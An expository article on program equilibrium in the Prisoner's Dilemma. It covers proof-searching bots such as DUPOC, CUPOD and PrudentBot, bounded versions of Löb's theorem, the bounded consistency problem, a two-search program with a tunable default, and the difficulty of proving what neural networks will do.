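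This version protects its player less than DUPOC does, because when both players cooperate with probability 0.9, each will sometimes get −1. But an opponent can't raise its average payoff by cooperating less often. If it provably cooperates with probability 0.9, it gets 1.8 on average, and if it cooperates less than that, the program defects and the opponent gets 0 or less.

Critch and colleagues take the result as evidence that their conclusions don't depend on the rigidity of logic, and suggest that programs with only probabilistic knowledge of each other might behave similarly. But the theorem covers programs that act at random and have definite proofs about each other's probabilities, not programs that are unsure what their opponent's code means. The reference page *Payor's Lemma* suggests that Payor's lemma may extend to uncertain reasoning in a way that Löb's theorem does not, but leaves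 the question open.

### Advice for institutions about to become transparent

Critch and colleagues apply the results to companies and other institutions, whose bylaws, policies and culture act as source code. Some institutions may be cooperating mainly because they don't understand each other well enough to predict defection. If they would defect as soon as they predicted it, they resemble CUPOD with a small budget. Once they can inspect each other, a prediction of defection may become self-fulfilling. Critch and colleagues therefore advise institutions that are about to reveal how they work to consider first moving from CUPOD-like policies to DUPOC-like ones.

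They also sketch how two DUPOC-like institutions might begin to cooperate. Representatives inspect each other's policies, culture and staff, and attach their findings to a signed "cooperative affidavit" predicting that both institutions will cooperate. Everyone involved can read it and conclude that the other side will cooperate, and each institution's policy is to cooperate once it has reached that conclusion. The affidavit only triggers policies that both institutions already have; it is not a contract and adds no penalties.

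The argument in the affidavit refers directly to itself instead of going through a sentence like Ψ. Critch and colleagues conjecture that Löb's theorem has a proof of this more natural form, and list it as an open problem. The theorem does not depend on the conjecture, but without such a proof the affidavit is a less faithful translation of the theorem.

The timing of the advice matters because, in the table for self-play, CUPOD does better than DUPOC when k is small. Two CUPOD-like institutions that cannot yet analyse each other get 2 each. If both adopt DUPOC-like policies too early, they get 0 each until the inspections are complete. If they open up first and change their policies later, they also get 0 each in the meantime. It is safest to open up and change policies at the same time. If only one institution changes its policy, it will defect against a CUPOD-like partner that cooperates,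 as Duclaux and colleagues proved for the corresponding programs.

Nobody has yet tested the advice on real institutions. Critch and colleagues point to research on self-fulfilling prophecies, including teachers' expectations of their students and speculative attacks on currencies. They also quote the economist Paul Krugman, who doubted that the currency crises of the 1990s supported the idea of self-fulfilling crises as strongly as some researchers had argued. Such studies show that predictions can bring about what they predict, but it is less clear that an institution would find a self-fulfilling prediction by reasoning about its partner's rules, as DUPOC does. According to Critch and colleagues, a reasoner must be able to derive beliefs from other beliefs, reason about those derivations, and refer to how much effort they take.

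### How large a budget is enough

The theorems guarantee that some budget is large enough but don't give a figure. An early objection was that the threshold might not be an ordinary number. Stevens (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Version of Löb's Theorem*, pointed out that the axioms of Peano Arithmetic also fit structures containing extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary one. No real program could reach a threshold of that kind.

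Duclaux and colleagues have since ruled this out for a concrete proof system, Peano Arithmetic with one extra axiom about the two actions. They proved that the threshold is an ordinary whole number and checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. They also proved the efficiency properties that the argument needs, which Critch and colleagues had assumed.

The threshold may still be enormous. Critch and colleagues assumed that the length of a verification is proportional to the length of the proof, but Duclaux and colleagues proved only that it grows no faster than a polynomial of degree 16. With a limit of √k characters for the proof of Ψ, verification could then take around k⁸ characters, far more than the budget. The argument still works with a much smaller limit, such as (log₂ k)² characters. Verification might then take (log₂ k)³² characters, which is less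 than k once k exceeds 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷. This threshold comes from the general bound, and a much smaller budget may be enough in practice.

Running the search is impractical. With an alphabet of 100 characters, there are 10²⁰ texts of ten characters, and each extra character multiplies that number by 100. Duclaux and colleagues therefore proved how their programs behave without running the searches.

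Critch and colleagues reply that the theorem does not depend on the order of the search. If both programs start by checking the proof that they cooperate, they finish in a fraction of a second. Programmers who know what kind of opponent to expect can supply such a proof in advance, but they need a different proof if the opponent's code differs in unexpected ways. Formal verification software has more flexible search methods, and Critch and colleagues conjecture that DUPOC could use them to cooperate with itself on an ordinary computer. They leave how much the two programs' code could then differ as an open problem.

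### Different code, budgets and proof systems

Barasz and colleagues also give a proof that covers two programs with different code. Let A be the statement that program 1 cooperates with program 2, and B the statement that program 2 cooperates with program 1. Program 2 cooperates if it finds a proof of A, so □A → B. Likewise, □B → A. If "A and B" is provable, then A and B are each provable, so these two implications give □(A and B) → (A and B). By Löb's theorem, A and B are both provable, and both programs cooperate.

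Their budgets can also differ, with a small change to the code. If writing down one program's budget takes more characters than the other program may use in a proof, the other program has no room for a proof about it. In the IndignationBot post, Critch fixes this by letting each program search a little further, depending on the size of its opponent's code. Any two such programs then cooperate if both budgets are above a certain threshold.

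DUPOC can also cooperate with an opponent that runs DUPOC to the end, with no time limit, and copies its action. A short proof that the copier cooperates would make DUPOC cooperate, and the copier would then cooperate too. The copier therefore cooperates if there is a short proof that it does, and as before, this leads both programs to cooperate when k is large. In practice, the copier would have to wait for DUPOC's whole search, which a tournament with a deadline would rarely allow.

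The programs do not need the same axioms either. Barasz and colleagues show that programs with unlimited searches cooperate if both proof systems include a common core in which the argument works, and if this core can prove that both systems include it. The systems can even contradict each other. A program that uses Peano Arithmetic plus the axiom "Peano Arithmetic is inconsistent" still cooperates with one that uses Peano Arithmetic plus the axiom "Peano Arithmetic is consistent".

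At least one of those systems is not sound, so the proof that DUPOC is never exploited no longer applies to a program that uses that system. Against opponents that always halt and don't act at random, however, it is enough for the system to be consistent and contain Peano Arithmetic. If such an opponent defects, the system can prove this by writing out each step of the opponent's computation. Because the system is consistent, it cannot also prove that the opponent cooperates, so DUPOC will not cooperate.

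### Opponents that a program can only partly read

Critch and colleagues find that DUPOC cooperates with a broad class of opponents, which they call G-fair. These are, roughly, programs that always cooperate with any program whose cooperation is easy to verify. DUPOC and its opponent must therefore each be able to easily verify that the other cooperates.

Both conditions assume that each program receives the other's real source code. Duclaux and colleagues relaxed this assumption by giving each program only a signal about its opponent's identity. Their version of DUPOC, which has a caution parameter, is exploitable because it cooperates when it calculates that provable cooperation is likely enough, and its opponent may still defect.

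They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes, and looked for equilibria in a set of eight programs. When the programs required a probability of at least 50%, an equilibrium with full cooperation first appeared at 14% transparency for signals based on behaviour and 7% for signals based on code structure. When they required 80%, the threshold for signals based on behaviour rose to 48%. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency. These figures assume that some proofs of unknown length do not fit within the budget. If they do fit, full cooperation is still possible at high transparency, but there is no longer a single threshold.

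The kind of information a signal reveals matters as well as the amount. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can always change what their programs do without changing what the other side observes, the only pure equilibrium outcomes are those of the original game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection. A player might learn a great deal about an opponent and still be unable to respond to a switch from cooperation to defection. Similarly, publishing an institution's bylaws would not be enough to sustain cooperation if its managers could depart from them without anyone outside noticing.

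## Why a failed search is hard for the opponent to verify

When two copies of DUPOC cooperate, both searches succeed and neither program reaches its default line. In many other matches, a search finds nothing and the program plays its default. An opponent that relies on proofs must prove that the search fails in order to predict such a program, and this proof may be too long for the opponent's budget. DUPOC against CUPOD is one such match.

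### DUPOC against CUPOD

Critch and colleagues conjectured in 2022 that DUPOC would defect and CUPOD would cooperate, but they left the question open. They pointed out that a simple symmetry argument for the conjecture has a gap. The two programs are mirror images, which suggests that they play opposite actions, and DUPOC cannot be the one that cooperates because it never cooperates with a defector. But exchanging C and D in the programs' code does not exchange them inside the proof checker that both programs use. If the proof system writes C as 0 and D as 1, for example, a statement about C might have a slightly shorter proof than the mirrored statement about D. At some budgets, one search would then succeed while the other narrowly failed.

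Duclaux and colleagues closed the gap in November 2026 by choosing a proof system that treats the two actions alike. It consists of Peano Arithmetic, a symbol for each action, and an axiom that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without fixing which is which. The axioms of Peano Arithmetic do not mention the actions, and the rules of logic apply to both action symbols in the same way. Swapping the two symbols throughout a valid proof therefore gives another valid proof of the same length, since length is the number of symbols.

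A proof normally refers to a program by a code number, which does not change when the action symbols are exchanged. A statement about CUPOD would therefore still be about CUPOD after the exchange, when it should be about DUPOC. Duclaux and colleagues solved this by giving a program and its mirror image a shared number and combining it with the two action symbols to form each name. The symbols appear in one order for the first program and in the other order for the second, so exchanging them turns each program's name into the other's.

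DUPOC searches for a proof of "CUPOD cooperates with DUPOC", and CUPOD searches for a proof of the mirror image, "DUPOC defects against CUPOD". If either statement has a proof of at most k characters, the other does too, so the two searches succeed or fail together. If both succeeded, CUPOD would defect even though DUPOC had found a proof that CUPOD cooperates, which is impossible in a sound system. Both searches therefore fail. DUPOC defects and its owner gets 3, while CUPOD cooperates and its owner gets −1.

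This holds at every budget, whereas the results for self-play need a large k. Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that any program and its mirror image play opposite actions against each other. The proof depends on the symmetry of their system. Without that symmetry, the two searches might give different results at some budgets.

In this match, CUPOD cooperates and DUPOC defects, but neither program finds a proof of what the other does. Proofs of both facts exist, since one could write out every step the programs take, but they are always longer than k characters. Raising k for both programs does not help, because each must then prove that a longer search fails.

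### Why failures are harder to prove than successes

The opponent can prove that a search succeeds by writing down the proof that the search finds and checking each line. To prove that a search fails, it has to rule out every text of up to k characters, which is far too many to check one at a time. A cleverer proof might rule out all the texts at once, but it will not always fit within k characters.

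Duclaux and colleagues demonstrate this with a program called AntiBot, which looks for a proof that it defects against itself and cooperates if it finds one:

```
def AntiBot_k(opponent):
    if proof_search(k, "AntiBot_k(AntiBot_k) == D"): return C
    return D                                   # default
```

Suppose there were a proof, at most k characters long, that AntiBot defects against itself. The search would find it and AntiBot would cooperate, so the system would have proved something false. A sound system therefore has no such proof, so the search fails and AntiBot does defect against itself by default.

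AntiBot defects because its search with budget k fails, but the previous paragraph showed that there is no proof of at most k characters that it defects. Some failed searches therefore have no certificate (a proof that the search fails) within the same budget.

A person can work out what AntiBot does in a few lines by assuming that the proof system is sound. The system itself needs more than k characters to prove the same result, even if k is a trillion, because it has no axiom stating that it is sound and no short proof of even its own consistency.

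AntiBot is contrived, but the same obstacle appears with two programs that people entered in a 2013 tournament. DBot runs its opponent against a constant defector and plays the opposite of the opponent's move. DUPOC defects against a constant defector, so DBot cooperates with DUPOC. To prove this, DUPOC would have to prove that its own search fails when it plays a constant defector. EBot cooperates with programs that defect against a constant defector and cooperate with a constant cooperator. DUPOC with a large budget does both, so EBot cooperates with it, but DUPOC has the same difficulty proving that EBot will cooperate.

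### A program that cooperates with almost everyone

To study the problem in a simple case, Duclaux and colleagues wrote CupodTrollBot, which cooperates with every program except exact copies of CUPOD:

```
def CupodTrollBot_k(opponent):
    if proof_search(k, "opponent is CUPOD_k"): return D
    return C                                   # default
```

When CupodTrollBot plays DUPOC, the statement it tries to prove is false. In a sound system its search must fail, so it cooperates at every budget. DUPOC would cooperate too if it could prove that CupodTrollBot cooperates. But CupodTrollBot cooperates only because its search fails, so DUPOC needs a proof of that failure in at most k characters, and the search itself also has a budget of k. If the proof fits, both programs cooperate and each player gets 2. If it doesn't, DUPOC defects and gets 3, while CupodTrollBot gets −1.

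Nobody knows which of these happens when k is large. The system can quickly prove that DUPOC is not CUPOD, since their texts differ. If it also had a proof of at most k characters that they are the same, the two proofs would form a contradiction. To rule out such a proof, it would be enough to prove that the system contains no contradiction of about k characters.

Conversely, a proof that the search fails is nearly a proof that the logical system contains no contradiction slightly shorter than k characters. A system can derive any statement from a contradiction, so one could extend a contradiction of that length to a proof that DUPOC is CUPOD, and the search would succeed. Duclaux and colleagues show that if the certificate fits within k characters, then for large k the system can prove that it has no contradiction of up to roughly k characters, and that this proof is only slightly longer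 than k. Both lengths differ from k by an amount that grows no faster than (log k)².

CupodTrollBot's policy is simple, so the difficulty comes from how its author wrote the program. If CupodTrollBot compared the two texts directly and cooperated when they differed, DUPOC could follow the comparison step by step and prove, with only a modest budget, that CupodTrollBot cooperates. Both versions cooperate with DUPOC, but only the direct one is sure to get a payoff of 2 in return.

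### How long is a proof of consistency?

Con(n) is the statement "no proof of at most n characters ends in a contradiction". If the system is consistent, Con(n) is true for every n, and the system can prove it for any particular n because there are only finitely many texts to check. Duclaux and colleagues call it the "bounded consistency problem" to determine whether Con(n) has a proof of about n characters.

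*Incompleteness in the finite domain* (Pudlák, 2016) surveys what logicians know about the length of these proofs. In 1979 Harvey Friedman showed that a proof of Con(n) needs at least n^ε characters, for some ε greater than 0 (unrelated to FairBot's ε). The argument uses a sentence, similar to AntiBot, that means "I have no proof of at most n characters". This sentence is true, so any proof of it must be longer than n characters. It has a short derivation from Con(n), so a very short proof of Con(n) would give a proof of the sentence with at most n characters, which is impossible.

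*On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) derives Gödel's theorem about consistency from this bound. If a system had a single proof that Con(n) holds for all n, substituting a particular number into it would lengthen the proof by only a multiple of the number of digits in n. For large n, the resulting proof of Con(n) would be shorter than Friedman's bound allows.

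Pudlák proved an upper bound on the length of the shortest proof of Con(n), which is polynomial in n for Peano Arithmetic and many similar systems. A proof of n characters can contain only formulas of limited complexity. The system can define truth for formulas of that complexity, then show that every line of such a proof is true and therefore that no line is a contradiction. For some systems with finitely many axioms and a convenient rule for naming objects, the upper bound is a constant multiple of n, and the lower bound is about n/(log n)².

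None of these bounds determines the outcome of the match. If k is a trillion and we ignore constant factors, Friedman's bound would require at least a million characters if ε were 1/2, and the stronger bound requires about 630 million. Both are far below DUPOC's budget of about n characters, so the certificate might fit. But the upper bounds don't guarantee that it does. Even a guarantee of at most 2n characters would not be enough, because that is about twice the budget.

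All this assumes that the two programs have equal budgets. If DUPOC's budget is a large enough polynomial in CupodTrollBot's, the certificate fits within it and both cooperate. For example, if a proof of Con(n) needs about n² characters, a DUPOC with a budget of a trillion could verify that searches of up to about a million characters failed. An author whose program cooperates by default therefore has some reason to give it a smaller budget than its likely opponents. Likewise, in simulations, the author with the cooperative default wanted the shorter time limit.

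A program could easily certify CupodTrollBot's failed search if it had stronger axioms. Pudlák notes that if a system can prove another system consistent, it can prove Con(n) for that system in a number of characters that grows only with the number of digits in n. The two programs can't both have this advantage, because two consistent systems of this kind cannot each prove the other consistent.

Verifying a failed search may be much harder when the opponent's axioms are weaker than the ones used in the search. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) discusses Pudlák's conjecture, which compares a system with the stronger system formed by adding an axiom that the original system is consistent. The conjecture is that the original system has no polynomial-length proofs of Con(n) for the stronger one. If the conjecture is right, a program with the weaker axioms will not always be able to verify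 a failed search in the stronger system, even with a polynomially larger budget. The conjecture will be hard to prove, because a proof would also show that P ≠ NP, which is itself an open problem.

The bounded consistency problem affects only some matches. Duclaux and colleagues examined all 78 pairings of twelve programs, including self-play, and determined the outcome of 69. The other nine depend on certificates of this kind, and each involves DUPOC or CIMCIC, which both defect by default. If the certificates don't fit, that program defects in all nine matches while its opponent cooperates.

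### PrudentBot's second check

PrudentBot depends on these certificates more heavily than DUPOC does. Barasz and colleagues designed it to cooperate with programs like DUPOC but to defect against a constant cooperator and earn 3. It cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent cooperates with it and that its opponent defects against a constant defector. A constant cooperator does not meet the second condition.

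The original PrudentBot has no limit on proof length. Suppose it plays an unlimited version of DUPOC, which defects against a constant defector because it finds no proof that the defector cooperates. To verify that DUPOC defects, PrudentBot has to prove that no such proof exists. Peano Arithmetic can't prove this. If it were inconsistent, it would prove everything, including that the constant defector cooperates, so proving that no such proof exists would also prove its own consistency, which it can't do.

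Barasz and colleagues therefore let PrudentBot run its second search in a stronger system, Peano Arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. That axiom easily implies that DUPOC finds no proof and defects. The first search stays in ordinary Peano Arithmetic, and Löb's theorem then implies that PrudentBot and DUPOC cooperate with each other, as do two PrudentBots. If both searches used ordinary Peano Arithmetic, PrudentBot would no longer cooperate with itself. Using an even stronger system for the second search would let PrudentBot cooperate with more opponents without making it exploitable.

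In 2014 Barasz and colleagues expected all their theorems to carry over to programs with limited searches, given "the right parameters". In 2016 Critch also thought the other programs would inevitably have limited versions. By 2022 Critch and colleagues were less certain and listed a limited version of PrudentBot as an open problem.

Duclaux and colleagues have since written a PrudentBot whose two searches use the same proof system and have a budget of k. If the certificates don't fit within that budget, it defects against all 14 programs in their comparison, including a copy of itself, so its moves against them are the same as a constant defector's. If the certificates do fit, it cooperates with DUPOC, CIMCIC, EBot and its own copy. Two PrudentBots get 0 each when the certificates don't fit and 2 each when they do.

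A natural repair would be to give the second search a much larger budget than the first. PrudentBot cooperates only if it finds both proofs, so to prove that it defects against a constant defector, it is enough to prove that its first, shorter search fails. By Pudlák's upper bound, the length of this proof is polynomial in the first budget, so it would fit within a sufficiently large second budget. Unequal budgets may therefore be the right parameters that Barasz and colleagues had in mind. The second search could also use a stronger proof system, as in the original, which would make the proof short.

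### CUPOD against CIMCIC, and DUPOC against DIMCID

Critch and colleagues left another match open, between CUPOD and CIMCIC. CIMCIC cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates", and otherwise defects. CUPOD never defects against a cooperator, which leaves three possible outcomes. Duclaux and colleagues proved that for large k the outcome depends on the two searches as follows, with CUPOD's action and payoff first:

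| Search that succeeds | Actions | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| CIMCIC's | C, C | 2, 2 |
| CUPOD's only | D, D | 0, 0 |
| Neither | C, D | −1, 3 |

The argument that CIMCIC and CUPOD both cooperate depends on a step that the system may be unable to justify within k characters. If CIMCIC cooperates, the statement "CIMCIC defects" is false, so the system has no proof of it. CUPOD's search then fails and CUPOD cooperates. CIMCIC's cooperation therefore implies CUPOD's, which is what CIMCIC has to prove. The step that may be hard to justify is the one from "this statement is false" to "the system has no proof of it".

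Mutual defection is possible only if the shortest proof that CIMCIC defects almost fills the budget, which would be a strange coincidence. To defect, CUPOD would have to find a proof that CIMCIC defects. A few more lines would turn this into a proof of "if CIMCIC cooperates, CUPOD cooperates", since an implication with a false first part counts as true. Critch and colleagues noticed that if the extra lines fitted within the budget, CIMCIC would find the longer proof and cooperate, contradicting the proof that it defects.

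That makes the other two outcomes look more likely, but Duclaux and colleagues have not ruled out any of the three. They proved that if either search succeeds at a large k, the system can prove in about k characters that it has no proof of a contradiction up to about k characters long. Showing that either search succeeds would therefore also solve the bounded consistency problem.

The open question of how DUPOC and DIMDID play against each other is equivalent to the open question for CUPOD and CIMCIC. DIMDID defects if it can prove "if I defect, my opponent defects" and otherwise cooperates, so it is CIMCIC with C and D exchanged. The same exchange turns CUPOD into DUPOC, so whatever CUPOD and CIMCIC do against each other, DUPOC and DIMDID do the reverse. CIMCIC against DIMDID is easier to settle. They play opposite actions because they are mirror images, and CIMCIC never cooperates with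 a defector, so CIMCIC defects and DIMDID cooperates.

When DIMCID has a large budget, DUPOC and DIMCID defect against each other. DIMCID is the variant of CUPOD that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". With a large budget, it finds this proof against every opponent, so it always defects. DUPOC then finds no proof that DIMCID cooperates, because that statement is false, and so it defects too. Critch and colleagues thought this match would be hard for the same reason as CUPOD against CIMCIC, but it needs no certificate of a failed search because DIMCID's search succeeds.

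### What a cooperative default earns from DUPOC

With a large budget, DUPOC cooperates with a constant cooperator but defects against CUPOD, even though both programs cooperate with it. The constant cooperator's code contains only the instruction to cooperate, so the proof that it cooperates is short. CUPOD first searches for a proof that its opponent will defect, and DUPOC can't prove that this search will fail. DUPOC's defection against CUPOD is a false defection as defined earlier. It raises DUPOC's payoff from 2 to 3 and lowers the payoff of CUPOD's owner by 3, leaving that owner worse off than the owner of a constant defector.

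DUPOC cooperates with programs that it can prove will cooperate, but it can't prove this about CUPOD, so it defects whatever CUPOD's default is. Replacing CUPOD's last line with an instruction to defect would therefore raise its owner's payoff from −1 to 0. Some opponents that a program can't predict would reward cooperation but can't verify it. An author estimating whether a third of unpredictable opponents will match a cooperative default should not count these as matches.

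A program that simulates its opponent can sometimes observe a default action that DUPOC can't prove. Duclaux and colleagues include a program called TitForTatBot, which runs its opponent against a constant cooperator and copies the result. In that simulated match, CUPOD finds no proof of defection and cooperates by default. TitForTatBot then cooperates with CUPOD, and both players get a payoff of 2. However, TitForTatBot has to wait for the whole proof search to finish, as does any program that simulates one.

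An author can also make some of CUPOD's default cooperation easier to verify by adding a line before the search that compares the opponent's text with DUPOC's and cooperates if they match. The new program still cooperates with DUPOC, but DUPOC can now prove this if its budget is large enough, which raises the payoff of the new program's owner from −1 to 2. Like CliqueBot, though, the added line fails to recognize DUPOC if its code contains even one extra space.

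## Searching for both proofs before falling back

CUPOD cooperates with DUPOC only because a search has failed. DUPOC can't verify the failure, so it defects and CUPOD's owner gets −1. Comparing the opponent's text with DUPOC's solves this problem for one exact text. A search for a proof that the opponent cooperates can do the same job however the opponent's author wrote the code. The program below tries that search first, then looks for a proof that the opponent defects, and plays its default only if it finds neither:

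```
def TwoSearch_k(opponent):
    # cooperation search
    if proof_search(k, "opponent(TwoSearch_k) == C"): return C
    # defection search
    if proof_search(k, "opponent(TwoSearch_k) == D"): return D
    return DEFAULT
```

DUPOC searches only for a proof that its opponent cooperates, and CUPOD searches only for a proof that its opponent defects. A program that runs both searches and defects by default is just a slower DUPOC, because it defects whether or not the defection search succeeds. The two-search program is mainly of interest to someone who wants to cooperate with undecided opponents at least some of the time, but doesn't want two copies of the program to defect against each other as two copies of CUPOD do.

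The published literature does not seem to cover this program. Critch and colleagues do not define it, and Duclaux and colleagues did not work out its matches. The results about it below are derived from published theorems, and nobody has checked them in Lean.

### Cooperation with a copy and with DUPOC

The argument that DUPOC cooperates with its copy also applies here, because the program searches for a proof of cooperation first. If there is a proof of at most k characters that two copies cooperate, then they cooperate. By the bounded version of Löb's theorem, they therefore do cooperate when k is large enough.

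This argument uses neither the defection search nor the default, so for large k, two copies cooperate whether the default is to cooperate, defect or toss a coin.

Critch and colleagues' proof for DUPOC and CIMCIC can be adapted to a match between the two-search program and DUPOC. Let q[k] be the statement that both programs cooperate, and suppose that q[k] has a proof of at most k/2 characters. Adding a few lines, with c characters in total, turns this into a proof that DUPOC cooperates, or into a proof that the two-search program does. If k is at least 2c, both proofs fit within the budget, so DUPOC's search and the cooperation search succeed and both programs cooperate. A short proof of q[k] would therefore make q[k] true, and the bounded theorem again gives mutual cooperation for large k. The same reasoning applies to two two-search programs with different defaults.

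### The same rule as CUPOD, with the opposite result

With a cooperative default, the two-search program defects only if it fails to find a proof that the opponent cooperates and then finds a proof that the opponent defects. In a sound system, a proof that the opponent defects rules out a proof that it cooperates, so the second search can succeed only if the first would fail. The program's outward behavior therefore follows CUPOD's rule, which is to defect if there is a proof that the opponent defects and otherwise cooperate. Yet with a large budget, two copies of CUPOD defect against each other, while two copies of the two-search program cooperate.

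The rule by itself allows two copies either to defect and have a proof that they do, or to cooperate and have no such proof. The outcome depends on which result the proof system can derive from the code.

For CUPOD, the system can show that a short proof of defection leads to defection, which is all Löb's theorem requires. The two-search program searches for a proof of defection only if it finds no proof of cooperation, so the system would also have to show that no short proof of cooperation exists. An outside observer can infer this from the system's soundness, but the system has no axiom stating that it is sound.

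The system can't prove this step for all large k. If it contained a contradiction, it could prove everything, and for large k it would have short proofs both that the copy cooperates and that it defects. The program would act on the first proof and cooperate, despite the proof of defection. To show that this never happens, the system would have to prove its own consistency, which it can't do, by Gödel's theorem. Löb's theorem therefore can't establish mutual defection here.

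The order of the searches matters. If the defection search comes first, the system can again show that a short proof of defection leads to defection, and two copies with a large budget defect whatever their default is. Suppose a cautious programmer adds a line above DUPOC's search that defects if there is a proof that the opponent defects. The new line lowers the payoff of two copies from 2 each to 0, even though, by soundness, DUPOC would already defect against such an opponent without it.

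The next table gives the owner's payoff when k is large.

| Opponent | DUPOC | CUPOD | Two searches, default C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Always defects | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DUPOC | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| A copy of itself | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| An undecided defector | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| An undecided cooperator | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The two-search program with a cooperative default also does well in self-play when k is too small for any relevant proof. Both copies then play their default and get 2 each, as two copies of CUPOD would, while two copies of DUPOC get 0 each. Neither this argument nor Löb's theorem covers the budgets between these small ones and the large ones where the theorem applies. Two copies could defect at such a budget only if the system had a proof of at most k characters that they defect. A few more lines would turn this into a proof that the cooperation search fails, and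 nobody knows whether a proof of that failure can be so short.

### CDEBot, a relative with three actions

The closest program in the literature is CDEBot. Critch and colleagues describe it only loosely and list its construction as an open problem. It plays an extended Prisoner's Dilemma with a third action, E for "encroach", which is more tempting and more harmful than defecting. A player who encroaches on a cooperator gets 4 and leaves the cooperator with −2. Two players get 2 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect and 0 each if both encroach. CDEBot cooperates if it can prove that both players will cooperate. If it can't, it defects if it can prove that both will defect. If it can prove neither, it encroaches.

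Critch and colleagues want CDEBot to reach mutual cooperation with DUPOC and mutual defection with EUPOD, a version of DUPOC that encroaches unless it can prove that its opponent defects. Mutual defection is the difficult part because CDEBot defects only after its search for mutual cooperation has failed. A proof that it defects must account for that failure, and it is unclear how to apply the bounded theorem. The same obstacle helps the two-search program in self-play, where it stops the system from deriving mutual defection.

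This is a general obstacle for programs that run several searches in order. *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT*, an online post, discusses a program that tries a list of proof searches and acts on the first success. It notes that later searches cannot assume the consistency of the systems used in earlier ones. One remedy is to strengthen the axioms after every failed search, so that later searches can prove that the earlier ones failed. This remedy is incomplete, because in one decision problem from the post, the strengthened program does worse than one that always takes the same action.

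A programmer could nevertheless use stronger axioms for the defection search alone, much as the original PrudentBot does for its second check. The search could then find proofs of defection for some opponents that defect only because their own searches fail. Two copies of the program would still cooperate, because the argument for their cooperation depends only on the cooperation search.

### How generous the default can be

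With a large budget, the default no longer affects self-play or the match with DUPOC, only how the program treats undecided opponents. Suppose the default is to cooperate with probability r, so that r = 0 is a defecting default and r = 1 is a cooperative one.

Two copies get 2 each. A player who switches to another program can get more than 2 only by defecting while the remaining two-search program cooperates. If the proof system is sound, this can happen only through the default line. A defector that stays undecided gets T with probability r and P otherwise, for an average of

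rT + (1 − r)P = 3r.

Mutual cooperation therefore remains an equilibrium only if 3r ≤ 2, or r ≤ 2/3. The same limit, (R − P)/(T − P), applies to ε in the ε-grounded FairBot.

FairBot's random cooperation benefits every defector, but a two-search program with a large budget gives a constant defector nothing, even if r is 2/3. It can also sustain cooperation in some games where FairBot can't, such as the one with T = 6. The cooperation search accepts only an opponent that is certain to cooperate, so an opponent that defects occasionally has to rely on the default. In the game with T = 6, the limit is r ≤ 1/3.

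Always cooperating (r = 1) gives an undecided defector 3 and fails the test whenever a player can submit such a program. Undecided defectors exist at every budget, because there are only finitely many texts of up to k characters. The program can therefore prove defection for only finitely many opponents, while infinitely many programs defect against it. A budget that grows with the length of the opponent's code would still leave some defectors undecided. A computable budget that was enough for every defector could be used to determine which programs halt, and no procedure can do that.

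However, in a contest with a fixed list of permitted programs, the organiser might be able to check that the list contains no undecided defector. Mutual cooperation would then be an equilibrium even with r = 1.

The limit lowers the payoff of an owner who would like to be more generous. Against ten undecided opponents, of which five match the default, two always cooperate and three always defect, a cooperative default earns 11. At r = 2/3 the owner averages about 9.3, or about 1.7 less. But the limit keeps mutual cooperation in equilibrium, because other authors no longer gain by submitting undecided defectors.

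### The reward for legible cooperation

When a program cannot prove what its opponent will do, its default action does not depend on the opponent's action, so the opponent always gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating. An opponent that cooperates can do better by making its cooperation easier to prove. The table lists the opponent's payoff under several defaults.

| r | Undecided defector | Undecided cooperator | Legible cooperator |
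|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| 1/3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2/3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

A cooperator gains 3(1 − r) by becoming legible, which is 3 if the default is to defect and 0 if the default is certain cooperation. This incentive is the best argument for defecting by default. Under that default, a legible cooperator also gets 2 more than an undecided defector, whereas at r = 2/3 the two get the same. Setting r slightly below 2/3, at 0.6 for example, gives legible cooperators an advantage of only 0.2.

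Critch and colleagues add that DUPOC also rewards the G-fair programs, which reward legible cooperation. A programmer who writes a legible program that cooperates with other legible programs can therefore expect to gain from its cooperation both with DUPOC and with other programs of its kind.

That second benefit does not require a defecting default. Critch's theorem about G-fair programs requires a program to cooperate once it finds a short enough proof that its opponent cooperates, but it does not restrict what the program does when it finds no proof. The two-search program therefore qualifies with any default, provided it allows a little extra budget for long opponents, as the theorem requires. G-fair programs cooperate with each other if their budgets are large enough, so a harsh default affects only opponents that they cannot predict.

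The incentive is useful only if authors can respond to it, and often they can do so without changing what their programs do. The version of CupodTrollBot that compares texts directly is an example. Levine (2026) makes a similar point in *Math for AI safety*, that some AI systems are easier to understand than others with the same inputs and outputs.

### Opponents that nobody can read

Other programmers may not have this option. Cooper and colleagues object that one can prove little or nothing about the output of a large neural network. If so, a program that defects by default will defect against every such network, including those that cooperate. A network that cooperated anyway would get −1. If the network would have matched the program's cooperation, each player would get 2 less than if both had cooperated.

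In principle, one can prove what a deterministic network outputs on a given input by writing out all the arithmetic. Duclaux and colleagues point out more generally that a successful simulation is itself a proof of what a program does. But the proof has to specify the network. If a network has 100 billion weights of ten digits each, the weights alone fill a trillion characters, unless they have a shorter description. A two-search program with a budget of a trillion characters would have no room left for the arithmetic, and a search through all texts in alphabetical order would never reach a proof that long.

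Rewarding legibility has little effect here, because the network's author can't replace the network with a page of readable code without losing whatever made it useful. According to Levine, even engineers often cannot understand the systems they build with current training methods. Levine proposes, among other tasks for mathematicians, finding methods that learn the same tasks more legibly. Until somebody finds such methods, a defecting default penalizes these authors for something they can't change.

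Some programmers could put the network inside a short program that decides whether to cooperate. If the short program cooperates whenever it can prove that its opponent cooperates, and uses the network only for other work, the opponent doesn't need to analyze the network. This doesn't help if the programmer wants the network to decide whether to cooperate.

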